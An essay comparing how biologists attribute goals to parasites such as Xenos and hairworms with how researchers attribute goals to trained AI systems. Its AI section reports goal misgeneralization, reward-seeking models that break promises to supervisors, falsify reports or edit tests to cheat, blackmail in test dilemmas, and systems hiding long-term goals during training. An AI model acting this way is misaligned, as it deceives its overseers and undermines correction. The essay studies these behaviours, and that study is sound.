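*Transcriptomics of an extended phenotype* (Geffre, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the life cycle of *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives inside the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. Its larvae enter wasp larvae in the nest and grow inside them. Once the wasp is an adult, the parasite pushes its front end out between two plates of the wasp's abdomen. A male then flies off to mate, but a female has no eyes or limbs and stays in the wasp for life.

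A female wasp that emerges in early summer normally becomes a worker, but one infected with the parasite *Xenos* does no work. She deserts the nest in midsummer and gathers on plants with infected wasps from other colonies, where the parasites mate. *Preference of Polistes dominula wasps for trumpet creepers* (Beani, Cappa and colleagues, 2018) describes late-summer gatherings in which 98% of the wasps carried the parasite. Uninfected future queens join them later, and they all spend the winter together. In spring the queens leave to start nests. Instead of starting nests, the infected wasps visit existing ones and flowers, where they leave *Xenos* larvae.

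If we treat *Xenos* as wanting to mate and then get its larvae into wasp nests, we would expect its host to behave much like this.

### Benefit is not enough

A change in an infected host, such as the lethargy of sleeping sickness, may serve the parasite, the host or both. Heil (2016), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: Cases, Patterns, and Remaining Doubts*, gives the example of a sneeze, which clears germs from the nose and also spreads them.

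Some researchers think the wasps' behaviour benefits both wasp and parasite, because their choice of plants can help the wasp to survive and the parasite to spread. The benefit is much clearer for a female *Xenos*, which has to stay alive inside the wasp until spring, than for the wasp. *Xenos* castrates its host, so a longer life brings the wasp no offspring of her own.

Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, points out that uninfected wasps do many of the same things. Some females that emerge early in the season leave the nest, gather, overwinter and try to breed the next spring. Some spring females take over nests that others founded. Infection might therefore set off behaviour the wasp already has, at the wrong time and in the wrong individual. Starks grants that nobody has recorded the whole sequence in a single uninfected wasp, but argues that anyone who thinks the parasite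 constructs the behaviour now has to show it.

Defenders of the intentional stance often reply, correctly, that it makes no claim about mechanism. But attributing a goal to a parasite is still a claim about past selection, so showing that an effect benefits the parasite isn't enough to show that it evolved for that benefit.

### Active and passive manipulation

Starks distinguishes two ways a parasite could change its host. In active manipulation, the parasite produces a specific signal, perhaps a hormone or a chemical that acts on nerves, which directs the host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread. In passive manipulation, infection alone triggers a response the host already has, and the parasite benefits from it.

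This is a distinction between mechanisms, and it leaves open whether selection favoured the effect. There are four possibilities for a wasp that deserts her nest:

| | Parasite sends a specific signal | Infection triggers an existing response |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favoured the effect on behaviour | The chemical evolved because it makes wasps leave | The parasite's position in the body evolved because it makes wasps leave |
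| Selection did not favour it | The chemical evolved to suppress the wasp's immune system, and also makes her leave | Any similar wound would make her leave |

"*Xenos* wants the wasp to leave" is true in both cases in the upper row and false in both in the lower one, so we can't use it to decide which column is right. Here the defenders are right that anyone who pictures the parasite controlling the wasp has added that idea themselves.

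People, including researchers, do sometimes attribute will to parasites. In the Scientific American blog post *You Know Those Parasites That Control Our Brains?*, a researcher who studied the lancet fluke as a doctoral student writes that scientists have little idea how such parasites hijack their hosts, and that they mostly decide whether a parasite is "willfully controlling the host" by assessing the evolutionary value of the change. Evolutionary value might help to show that selection favoured a change, but it can't show that the parasite controls anything.

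Starks recommends passive manipulation as the null model, to be assumed until evidence rules it out. He borrows the reasoning from Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. He also suggests that passive manipulation may evolve first. A parasite that happens to benefit from a host's response to injury could later evolve ways to strengthen or prolong that response.

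### A parasite made of nylon

Starks's evidence comes from an experiment originally designed to find out how much energy a wasp spends on fighting a parasite. Two students in his laboratory inserted a sterile nylon thread 2 mm long into the abdomens of workers to imitate a protruding *Xenos*. They expected the wasps to use more energy afterwards, but the wasps tended to use less.

The students also put 13 nests in a field enclosure and gave one worker from each a nylon implant. They anaesthetized, weighed and prodded a second worker from each nest, then returned her without an implant. Six of the 13 implanted wasps deserted their nests, compared with one of the 13 controls. Nylon has no genes and sends no signals, so desertion doesn't require a living parasite.

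The numbers are small, and Starks calls the results hypothesis-generating. The data file with the desertion counts survives without a record of the original statistical test, though an archived image gives *P* = 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives 0.07 if we ignore the pairing of wasps by nest. An exact test that uses the pairing gives 0.06 or 0.13, depending on whether the control that deserted shared a nest with an implanted wasp that also deserted.

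The evidence on energy use is harder to check, because only figures and notes remain. They show that carbon dioxide production fell more in 34 implanted wasps than in 16 controls (*P* = 0.005). In 19 wasps, the strength of the immune reaction to the nylon did not predict the change in carbon dioxide, which suggests that the fall was not simply a result of that reaction. But a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

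The experiment also has gaps. The controls had no puncture, so the wound alone might have caused the desertion. The students put the nylon between plates on the underside of the abdomen, whereas *Xenos* protrudes between plates on the upper side. The experiment reproduced only the first steps and did not show implanted wasps gathering with others, surviving the winter or visiting nests in spring, the steps that bring *Xenos* to a mate and its larvae to new hosts.

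Starks proposes further experiments that could separate the two mechanisms:

| Experiment | Result that would favour passive manipulation | Result that would favour active manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Put implants in different parts of the abdomen | Wasps desert wherever the implant is | They desert only when it is where *Xenos* protrudes (though this could also be a passive trigger tied to one site) |
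| Compare a puncture with a lasting implant | Either one is enough | Neither reproduces the full effect of infection |
| Apply the parasite's secretions without an implant | No effect | Wasps desert |
| Compare wasps with different numbers of parasites | Beyond some threshold, more parasites make little difference | The effect keeps growing with the number of parasites |
| Compare brain gene activity in infected, implanted, control and naturally dispersing wasps | Infected wasps resemble natural dispersers or implanted wasps | Infected wasps show a pattern that no uninfected wasp reaches |

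None of these tests would be decisive alone. Starks says the predictions about parasite numbers are not "ironclad", and a chemical signal could also have a threshold. The test of secretions is probably the most informative, because a positive result would be hard to explain as a response to injury.

### Brains that resemble a queen's

Geffre and colleagues had already compared gene activity in the brains of infected wasps, workers and future queens. They predicted that infected wasps, which would normally be workers, would have gene activity closer to that of future queens. They collected wasps in Tuscany in 2009 and sequenced 14 samples, each combining two to four brains. They collected the infected wasps before the wasps deserted their nests, so desertion could not have caused the differences in gene activity.

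The prediction held, with some qualifications. When Geffre and colleagues grouped the samples by overall gene activity, infected wasps fell closer to future queens than to workers. But infected wasps differed significantly from workers in only 51 genes, compared with 90 for future queens. Workers and future queens differed from each other in 305, so an infected wasp is better described as something in between.

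Of the 51 genes that distinguished infected wasps from workers, 14 also distinguished future queens from workers. Among the 8,484 genes compared, we would expect an overlap of only about two by chance. The changes in these 14 genes were also closely matched in size across the two comparisons. However, both comparisons used the same worker samples. If a gene happened to be unusually inactive in those workers, it would look more active in both infected wasps and future queens, which would inflate the overlap and the match in size.

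The results support the idea that infection draws on the wasp's own ability to develop as a worker or a queen, but they don't show that *Xenos* directs the change. A specific signal from the parasite could produce a queen-like brain, but so could an injury that triggers the wasp's own programme for leaving early. The article's subtitle says that "parasite manipulation" shifts the activity of these genes, but Geffre and colleagues write in the discussion that they can't tell whether the changes cause the behaviour or result from it. They also can't tell whether the parasite alters gene activity directly or through other changes in the wasp's body.

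### The missing link

Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argue that most research on mechanisms records that a parasite entered a host and that the host's chemistry later changed, but not what connects the two. One of their examples is a parasitic wasp whose larvae grow in a caterpillar. When the larvae emerge, the caterpillar clears a substance called octopamine from its blood much more slowly. This may stop the caterpillar from feeding and so let the larvae leave safely. But the caterpillar's immune defences, or the processes that keep its body stable, could also cause the change.

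Herbison and colleagues want researchers to look for a "manipulation factor", a substance released by the parasite that changes the host's behaviour to the parasite's benefit, and for the part of the parasite that makes it. They compare the problem to smoking. If we knew only that smokers had more dopamine in their brains, we would have a correlation but not its cause, which is nicotine. The jewel wasp is one of the few parasites for which researchers have comparable evidence. The wasp stings a cockroach in the brain, and the venom interferes with certain nerve cells. The cockroach then no longer starts walking on its own, so the wasp can lead it to a burrow.

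To find such factors in other parasites, they suggest looking for genes that a parasite switches on when its host's behaviour changes, and following what those genes produce. That could rule out many explanations based only on the host, but it would not always establish the parasite's goal. In the smoking example, tobacco plants made nicotine, which protects them from insects, long before anyone smoked it, so finding the substance that causes addiction doesn't show that selection favoured it for causing addiction. Similarly, Heil notes that a parasite might raise its host's testosterone to weaken the immune system, with the change in the host's behaviour only a side effect.

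Herbison and colleagues also come close to inferring a control mechanism from its apparent purpose when they write that if changes in a host are adaptive for the parasite, molecules from the parasite must have produced them. But selection could favour a *Xenos* that protrudes where it irritates the wasp most, even if it makes no special molecule. A search for manipulation factors that found nothing would be evidence against active manipulation, but not against attributing the goal to the parasite.

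Li and Poulin (2025), in *Alteration of host gene and protein expression by manipulative parasites*, reviewed 23 combinations of host and parasite. In 17 of them, infection changed the activity of host genes or proteins involved in the nervous system, but the review found no clear pattern shared by unrelated parasites. Their figure captions call the parasite a "puppeteer" and the changes in the host "molecular strings", even though they conclude that in most cases researchers still need to establish causality.

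### How a story becomes a fact

Doherty (2020), in *When fiction becomes fact*, argues that such words have become more common in scientific papers over the past two decades and may be shaping what people believe about parasites. For the press, he searched Google for "parasite" together with "manipulation", "mind", "hijack" or "zombie", picked articles at random from the first five pages of results, and made a word cloud from their headlines. For the scientific literature, he searched the Web of Science database, assessed the papers individually and grouped them by year.

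The word cloud shows what sensational coverage looks like, but not how common it is, because three of the four search terms were themselves sensational. The trend in scientific papers is more important, but research on host manipulation grew quickly over the same period. The number of papers about "zombies" would have risen even if each researcher had been no more likely to use the word, so the share of papers matters more than the number.

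Doherty says only that repeated use of catchy words could unintentionally hamper understanding. The concern is that repetition itself leads people to believe a claim, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. He traces exaggerated claims about several well-known parasites, including hairworms and *Toxoplasma*. A test with other predators did not support the claim that *Toxoplasma* draws rodents to cats in particular.

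Research on hairworms shows how a claim can go beyond its evidence. *Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* (Thomas and colleagues, 2002) reports experiments with crickets and two years of observations of infected insects at an outdoor swimming pool. Infected crickets were more likely to jump into water, but the results did not support the claim that they detect water from far away. Thomas and colleagues suggested that infected insects first move erratically and then enter water.

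Fourteen years later, Heil cited this research for the claim that infected crickets "seek water and jump into it", in a review that elsewhere urges readers to consider other explanations. Herbison and colleagues, who complain that the field relies too much on narratives, also write that hairworms make their hosts seek water. Li and Poulin write that water-seeking "has long been known". The later maze experiment by Coates and colleagues also did not support the claim.

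The claim about mechanism has become more certain in the same way. Researchers who analysed proteins from infected crickets wrote that molecules made by the worm may act directly on the development of the cricket's central nervous system. BioMed Central's 2023 blog post *Horizontal gene transfer explains the origin of parasite molecules* drops the "may" and states that the worms produce molecules that alter this development.

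Talk of the cricket's "suicide" can also mislead, because the worm needs only to get out into water and does not need the cricket to die. In *Meet the B.C. scientist trying to solve the mystery*, an item about Doherty's own research on hairworms, CTV News says that infected insects usually drown, and calls the worms "mind-controlling" in the headline. The broadcaster KQED reports that most crickets in the laboratory survive the worm's exit. Outdoors, a cricket in a stream may well drown or be eaten by a trout.

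"The worm wants to reach water" doesn't imply that the cricket looks for water, that the worm controls its brain or that the cricket dies, so a defender of the intentional stance can reasonably say that none of these exaggerations follows from the goal. "Zombie" and "mind control" describe a mechanism, and someone could use them without mentioning a goal. But the goal makes the exaggerations easy to believe, because a reader who thinks of the worm as a person will expect the cricket to search for water and may not notice that nobody has found such a search. This is a milder version of Godfrey-Smith's charge that agent talk is a trap, and the hairworm literature gives it some support. Writers can avoid the problem by stating what the parasite needs and what the host does in separate sentences, with separate evidence.

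### Does goal talk lead to better experiments?

A second reply is that talk of goals has suggested experiments that nobody would have thought of by looking only at mechanisms. The best evidence comes from research on two worms in one host. Hafer and Milinski paired an older tapeworm with a younger one because their interests conflicted, and a list of chemical changes would not have suggested that pairing. In sticklebacks, a similar pairing even led them to a simple mechanism, hunger, which requires no special control over the fish's brain.

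Other useful experiments began with mechanisms. The students who put nylon into wasps were studying the cost of an immune response, not manipulation. Li and Poulin describe how a survey of proteins in crickets with hairworms found changes in a family of proteins related to vision. This led researchers to test whether infected crickets are attracted to light, and they are. At night, water reflects more light than its surroundings, so the attraction may help bring crickets to it. Someone who thought only about what the worm wants would have had little reason to test light.

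The reply therefore supports using goals alongside other methods, but it doesn't show that goals are better at suggesting experiments. For *Xenos*, researchers can test a goal and a mechanical trigger together. A female parasite needs her wasp to live through the winter, while a male needs his only until he flies off to mate in summer. If selection has shaped the effect on the wasp, we might expect wasps carrying only a female to build up more winter reserves than those carrying only a male, even before the male leaves. If the wasp is just responding to injury, we have no reason to expect this difference unless the two sexes injure it differently, which researchers could check with implants shaped like each sex.

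## What goal should be attributed to a trained AI system?

Biologists guess a parasite's goal from what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, and people can similarly guess the goal of many AI systems from what their training favoured. In reinforcement learning, a system such as a neural network attempts a task many times, and a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones. The developers choose the tasks and the reward, but nobody writes a goal into the system.

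Developers know exactly what they rewarded, which gives them an advantage over biologists, who must work out past selection from a parasite's life cycle. But a reward can strengthen several tendencies at once, and developers can't tell from the reward alone which of them will guide the system in a new situation.

### What training strengthens

The comparison with natural selection can be made exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived for reinforcement learning the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes between generations. Let *s* be the degree to which an attempt shows some trait, and let *ω* be the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the same attempt always gets the same *s*, the average level of the trait changes by

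Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

The covariance on the right is positive when the attempts that became more likely tend to show the trait. Suppose half of a system's attempts succeed, and one training step makes successes 1.2 times as likely and failures 0.8 times as likely. If 60% of successes and 40% of failures show the trait, the share of attempts that show it rises from 50% to 52%, even if nobody rewarded the trait itself.

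Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it, if the trait tends to occur in answers that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they made the reward depend only on an answer's hidden quality. Traits that tended to occur in good answers became more common, and traits that tended to occur in bad ones became rarer. They found the same effect when they rewarded a small language model only for correct answers and it learned to follow users' wrong hints. They compare the effect to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also had floppy ears within a few generations. A behaviour that training made common may therefore be a by-product that doesn't serve the system's goal.

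This equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them, because to use it we must already know how each step changed the probabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate forecast, also borrowed from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *π* of attempts, its log-odds *L* change at a rate of

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηgπ*(1 − *π*),

where *g* is the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives and *κη* is a constant that depends on the training recipe. For the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts rise about 25 times more slowly than those of one that occurs in half of them. A forecast therefore needs to include what the system tended to do before this training, as well as what the developers rewarded. When two behaviours earn the same reward, training may simply amplify the one that was more common at the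 start, a pattern that *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer".

### Three kinds of candidate

*What goals will AIs have?*, an online list of hypotheses about advanced systems, includes three kinds of goal that training might produce:

- **The intended goal:** what the developers wanted, perhaps in a distorted form.
- **Reward:** scoring highly, whatever the score happens to measure.
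- **A proxy:** something that went along with reward in training but may not do so elsewhere.

All three can lead to the same behaviour in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Here is what four possible goals predict:

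| Level | Collect the coin (intended) | Obtain reward | Move right (proxy) | Reach the end wall (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Run to the end | Run to the end | Run to the end | Run to the end |
| Coin moved | Go to the coin | Go to the coin | Run to the end | Run to the end |
| Coin moved, end wall can be walked through | Go to the coin | Go to the coin | Go through the wall | Stop at the wall |
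| Coin moved and worthless, a gem earns points instead | Go to the coin | Go to the gem | Run to the end | Run to the end |

The last row is an invented test. Its prediction for a reward-seeking agent assumes that the agent can find out that the gem earns points.

### What happened when the coin moved

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded. Like the hairworm-infected mantid on asphalt, the agent follows a feature that used to lead to the right place.

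The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, which is consistent with a goal of moving right but not with a goal of reaching the wall. The agent's behaviour on the training levels could not have shown which of these proxies it had learned.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, while the actor's moves fit the goal of going right. Okasha's condition for attributing a goal to a whole organism was unity of purpose, which even this small system did not fully meet.

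Langosco and colleagues found other proxies in maze games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half. It occasionally got stuck trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

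Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the original result, and also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. In one of the mazes, the agent kept relying on the reward's usual location until the reward could appear across quite a large region.

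A later experiment shows that an agent's success rate can be a poor guide to its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level collected 59.13% of the moved coins. This is weak evidence that the coin was its goal, because a baseline agent collected 55.50%. An agent running through a level often bumps into the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A different kind of agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, did turn back for the coin.

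### Is reward what a trained system aims at?

Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that a system doesn't necessarily want reward just because training selects for it. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. The adjustment strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded actions, and those processes need not involve any idea of reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes this as a view in which reward "chisels" a mixture of context-dependent patterns into the system.

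CoinRun fits this argument because the agent chose its moves from images of the game, which gave it no obvious way to learn about reward separately from coins, walls and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about people, who evolved under selection for reproduction but tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

Turner's argument doesn't affect the weaker claim that a system behaves as it does because similar behaviour earned reward. A fluke "wants" to reach a sheep in this sense. But the claim is compatible with every candidate goal in the table, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves.

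The argument also doesn't rule out systems that aim at reward. A system that can read and reason about its own training might work out what earns a high score and try to produce that. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes reward seekers as models that come to care about whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such systems.

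Mallen and Shlegeris try to put the rival views into one framework, the behavioral selection model. In this model, a system contains patterns, such as motivations, that influence its behaviour, and training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the consequences of that behaviour. We should therefore expect a trained system to have motivations that led it to behave in ways that strengthened those motivations. Several quite different motivations fit this description. A system could score well in training because it wants reward, because it has a patchwork of useful drives, or because it has an unrelated long-term goal and expects that behaving well in training will help it pursue that goal later.

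The behavioral selection model narrows the possible motivations, since any that led to low scores should have faded. But it doesn't distinguish between motivations that scored equally well. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use the system. To choose between the remaining motivations, we would need to know which ones the system was likely to have at the start and which are easiest for training to produce.

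The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out reflection. A capable system might think about its own motivations and revise them, which no fluke can do, so the comparison with parasites gives no guidance on this point. A comment on Mallen and Shlegeris's post adds that selection continues to shape a system that keeps learning after its release. A prediction about such a system would have to specify the date it applies to.

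### Does varied training favour seeking reward?

Arguments like these identify which motivations could survive training, but not how strongly training favours each. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. One possible pressure is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a mathematical toy model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

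An example with invented numbers shows why this might be so. Suppose a system makes 1,000 training attempts, divided equally among *k* kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind of task gains 0.02 units of strength from each attempt at that kind, so it ends with a strength of 20/*k*. A general strategy, such as working out what the scorer wants, gains only 0.01 units per attempt, but it gains them from every kind of task. If it starts 5 units behind, it ends with a strength of 5, which makes it stronger than the habit when there are more than four kinds of task.

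With one kind of task, the habit scores 20 and the general strategy scores 5. With four kinds their scores are equal, and with ten the general strategy is ahead by 5 to 2. If the general strategy had started 8 units behind, it would have needed more than ten kinds of task to get ahead. The more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. The less likely a system is to reason about reward at first, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning dominates.

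Strategies other than seeking reward also work in many environments. One reader of *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example. The argument therefore supports general strategies as a class, and it needs a further step to favor reward-seeking over, say, doing what the user asked.

It also seems to conflict with CoinRun, where more variety led the agent to learn the intended goal. But both results could come from the same process, in which variety eliminates goals that fail in some of the training environments. Moving right fails once some coins are elsewhere, so the agent learns to pursue the coin. Collecting coins would fail in turn if some levels awarded points for gems. Seeking reward never fails in this way, whatever the developers decide to score. If so, the effect of variety should depend on how often the scoring departs from what the developers intended. If the scoring always matches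 their intentions in training, variety alone gives no reason to expect the system to seek reward rather than the intended goal, although it might still do so if seeking reward is easier to learn.

### Calculating whether something has a goal

Langosco and colleagues attributed a goal to the agent by watching it and finding a description that fitted its behaviour. Such descriptions can be empty, as Dennett showed with a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. To guard against this, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a calculation that compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. The "device" description, their counterpart of Dennett's physical stance, is a rule that gives an output for each input. The "agent" description, their counterpart of his intentional stance, gives a function that the system is optimising.

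Neither description is complete until we say which rule or which goal we mean, so the calculation averages over all of them. If *τ* is the path that the system took, then

*p*(*τ* | agent) = Σ *p*(*τ* | goal) × *p*(goal)

*p*(*τ* | device) = Σ *p*(*τ* | rule) × *p*(rule),

where the sums run over every goal and every rule under consideration. If we thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as *p*(*τ* | agent) divided by the sum of the two.

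Suppose a maze has 20 squares, each equally likely to be the goal, and something in the maze takes the shortest route along six squares to a dead end.

1. **Device.** If we know nothing about the rule, each of the four possible moves is equally likely in every new square. The probability of this path is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024.
2. **Agent.** Suppose that an agent takes the best next step 90% of the time. If its goal is the dead end, the probability of the path is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Only one goal in 20 is the dead end, and the other goals make the path so unlikely that we can ignore them. That leaves 0.53/20, or about 0.027.
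3. **Comparison.** The probability that it is an agent is 0.027/(0.027 + 0.00024), or about 99%.

Each direct step multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 3.6, but if we don't know the goal in advance, we have to divide the odds by 20 to account for choosing a goal that fits the behaviour. A lectern's behaviour can't make up for that division, because the rule "stay put" already predicts everything the lectern does.

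Langosco and colleagues used this method on a simulated maze. When the goal moved, one policy still went reliably to the old location. Its path was about eight million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its calculated probability of being an agent was only 6.7%. The method therefore distinguished a system that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working.

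The same reasoning can help to identify the goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent that wants the coin would collect it in 95% of the altered levels, while one that only runs right would collect it by accident in 55.5%. Levels like those in training don't change the odds between the two goals, however many there are, because both goals predict the same behaviour. In the altered levels, each missed coin multiplies the odds that the agent only runs right by about nine, while each collected coin divides them by only 1.7. Collecting 59 coins in 100 altered levels would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the agent did not want the coin, even though it succeeded more often than it failed.

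These calculations can only compare goals that someone has listed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to assign each goal a prior probability, and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute for large systems.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues instead score how goal-directed a system is with respect to a particular goal, using a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score is zero if the goal concerns something the system can't influence, and it stays the same if we multiply all the goal's values by a constant.

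Any such measure has to account for the fact that every system perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting researchers define the goal by the state of the world, leaving out the system's actions. For CoinRun, that would allow "be at the right-hand end" but not "press these buttons in this order". They also hope to extend the measure to goals defined by a network's internal states. That could provide evidence that behaviour in training can't, since an agent whose goal is the coin and one that only runs right might differ internally before anyone moves the coin.

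## How well have goal attributions predicted what AI systems do?

Researchers could move the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned. A large language model is harder to test. Developers first train the model to continue text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions, writing programs and carrying out tasks. The reward comes from a grader, usually a program, that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims at a high score will behave just like one that aims to help its users.

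Predictions about AI systems have to meet the same conditions as predictions about parasites. Most importantly, researchers have to make them in advance, and rival explanations have to predict something different.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends more on what it believes the grader rewards. They expected that it would, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model earn reward in almost any task. To measure reward-seeking, they had to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changed too.

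Højmark and colleagues trained the models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and style guides about what the grader preferred. The researchers left out descriptions of models acting on these preferences, so that the models would have no behaviour to copy. They also did not describe the preferences in each task's instructions, because models sometimes recognise such instructions as a test. One model wrote that it should follow the users' preference because that was what graders would reward.

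In early trials, a model that learned one party's preference often inferred that other parties shared it. A model that followed the grader might then only have been trying to help users. To prevent this, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in programs and that users prefer single ones, while a second copy learned the reverse. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copies use double quotation marks, the measure is

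ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

The measure is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the users. Similarly, in the experiments that put two worms of different ages into one copepod, the worms' goals called for opposite behaviour.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. The researchers tested three choices of programming style that have no right answer, and put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the latest version sided with the grader more than the earliest did, whichever party the grader conflicted with. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the versions differed much less.

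One rival explanation for the rise is that later versions absorbed the documents better. The conflicts that did not involve the grader are evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, because a model that cared equally about users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it had learned their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The rise was clear in two of the four sets of tasks they examined most closely, but smaller and less certain in the other two.

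### A promise to a supervisor

They then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
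|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify a report.

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal. We would expect this if the late version already assumed that its grader rewards completion. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

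This is one of the best tests of a goal attribution in any AI system. The researchers predicted the change from what training rewards and measured both its direction and its size. However, they had some reason to expect the result, because earlier research had found that o3 wrote more about graders as the same training run went on. The result also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, we could not be sure there was none.

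They also tried the method on two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat at programming tasks by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating. If the method works, these models should side with the grader more than the originals did, and they generally did. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

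Attributing beliefs improves the predictions here, although it added nothing for a fluke. The two copies of the late version had the same training history up to the last step and faced the same task with the same instructions. Someone who attributed to the model only the goal of a high score could not have predicted which copy would usually break its promise. They would also have needed to know what each copy had learned about the grader. "Belief" here need only mean stored information that affects behaviour.

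The experiment doesn't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. It might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. The two could lead to quite different behaviour when no grader is present, so attributing reward-seeking to the model is a poor guide to what it would do then.

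### Near copies of a test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them in fictional dilemmas where a model could advance its assigned goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this, using its average rate of misbehavior across three tests. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

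| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, with an assistant that does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with an assistant that also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

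Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by how little it helped to train a model on thousands of examples of refusing to blackmail people, even on a test that closely resembled the examples. It would be natural to predict that a model trained this way would have the goal of not blackmailing people. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of examples that resembled the test, but the set in which it also gave ethical reasons worked much better. Training on examples in which the model gave a user advice, and faced no dilemma itself, worked as well as the largest set of examples resembling the test, with less than 1/28 of the text.

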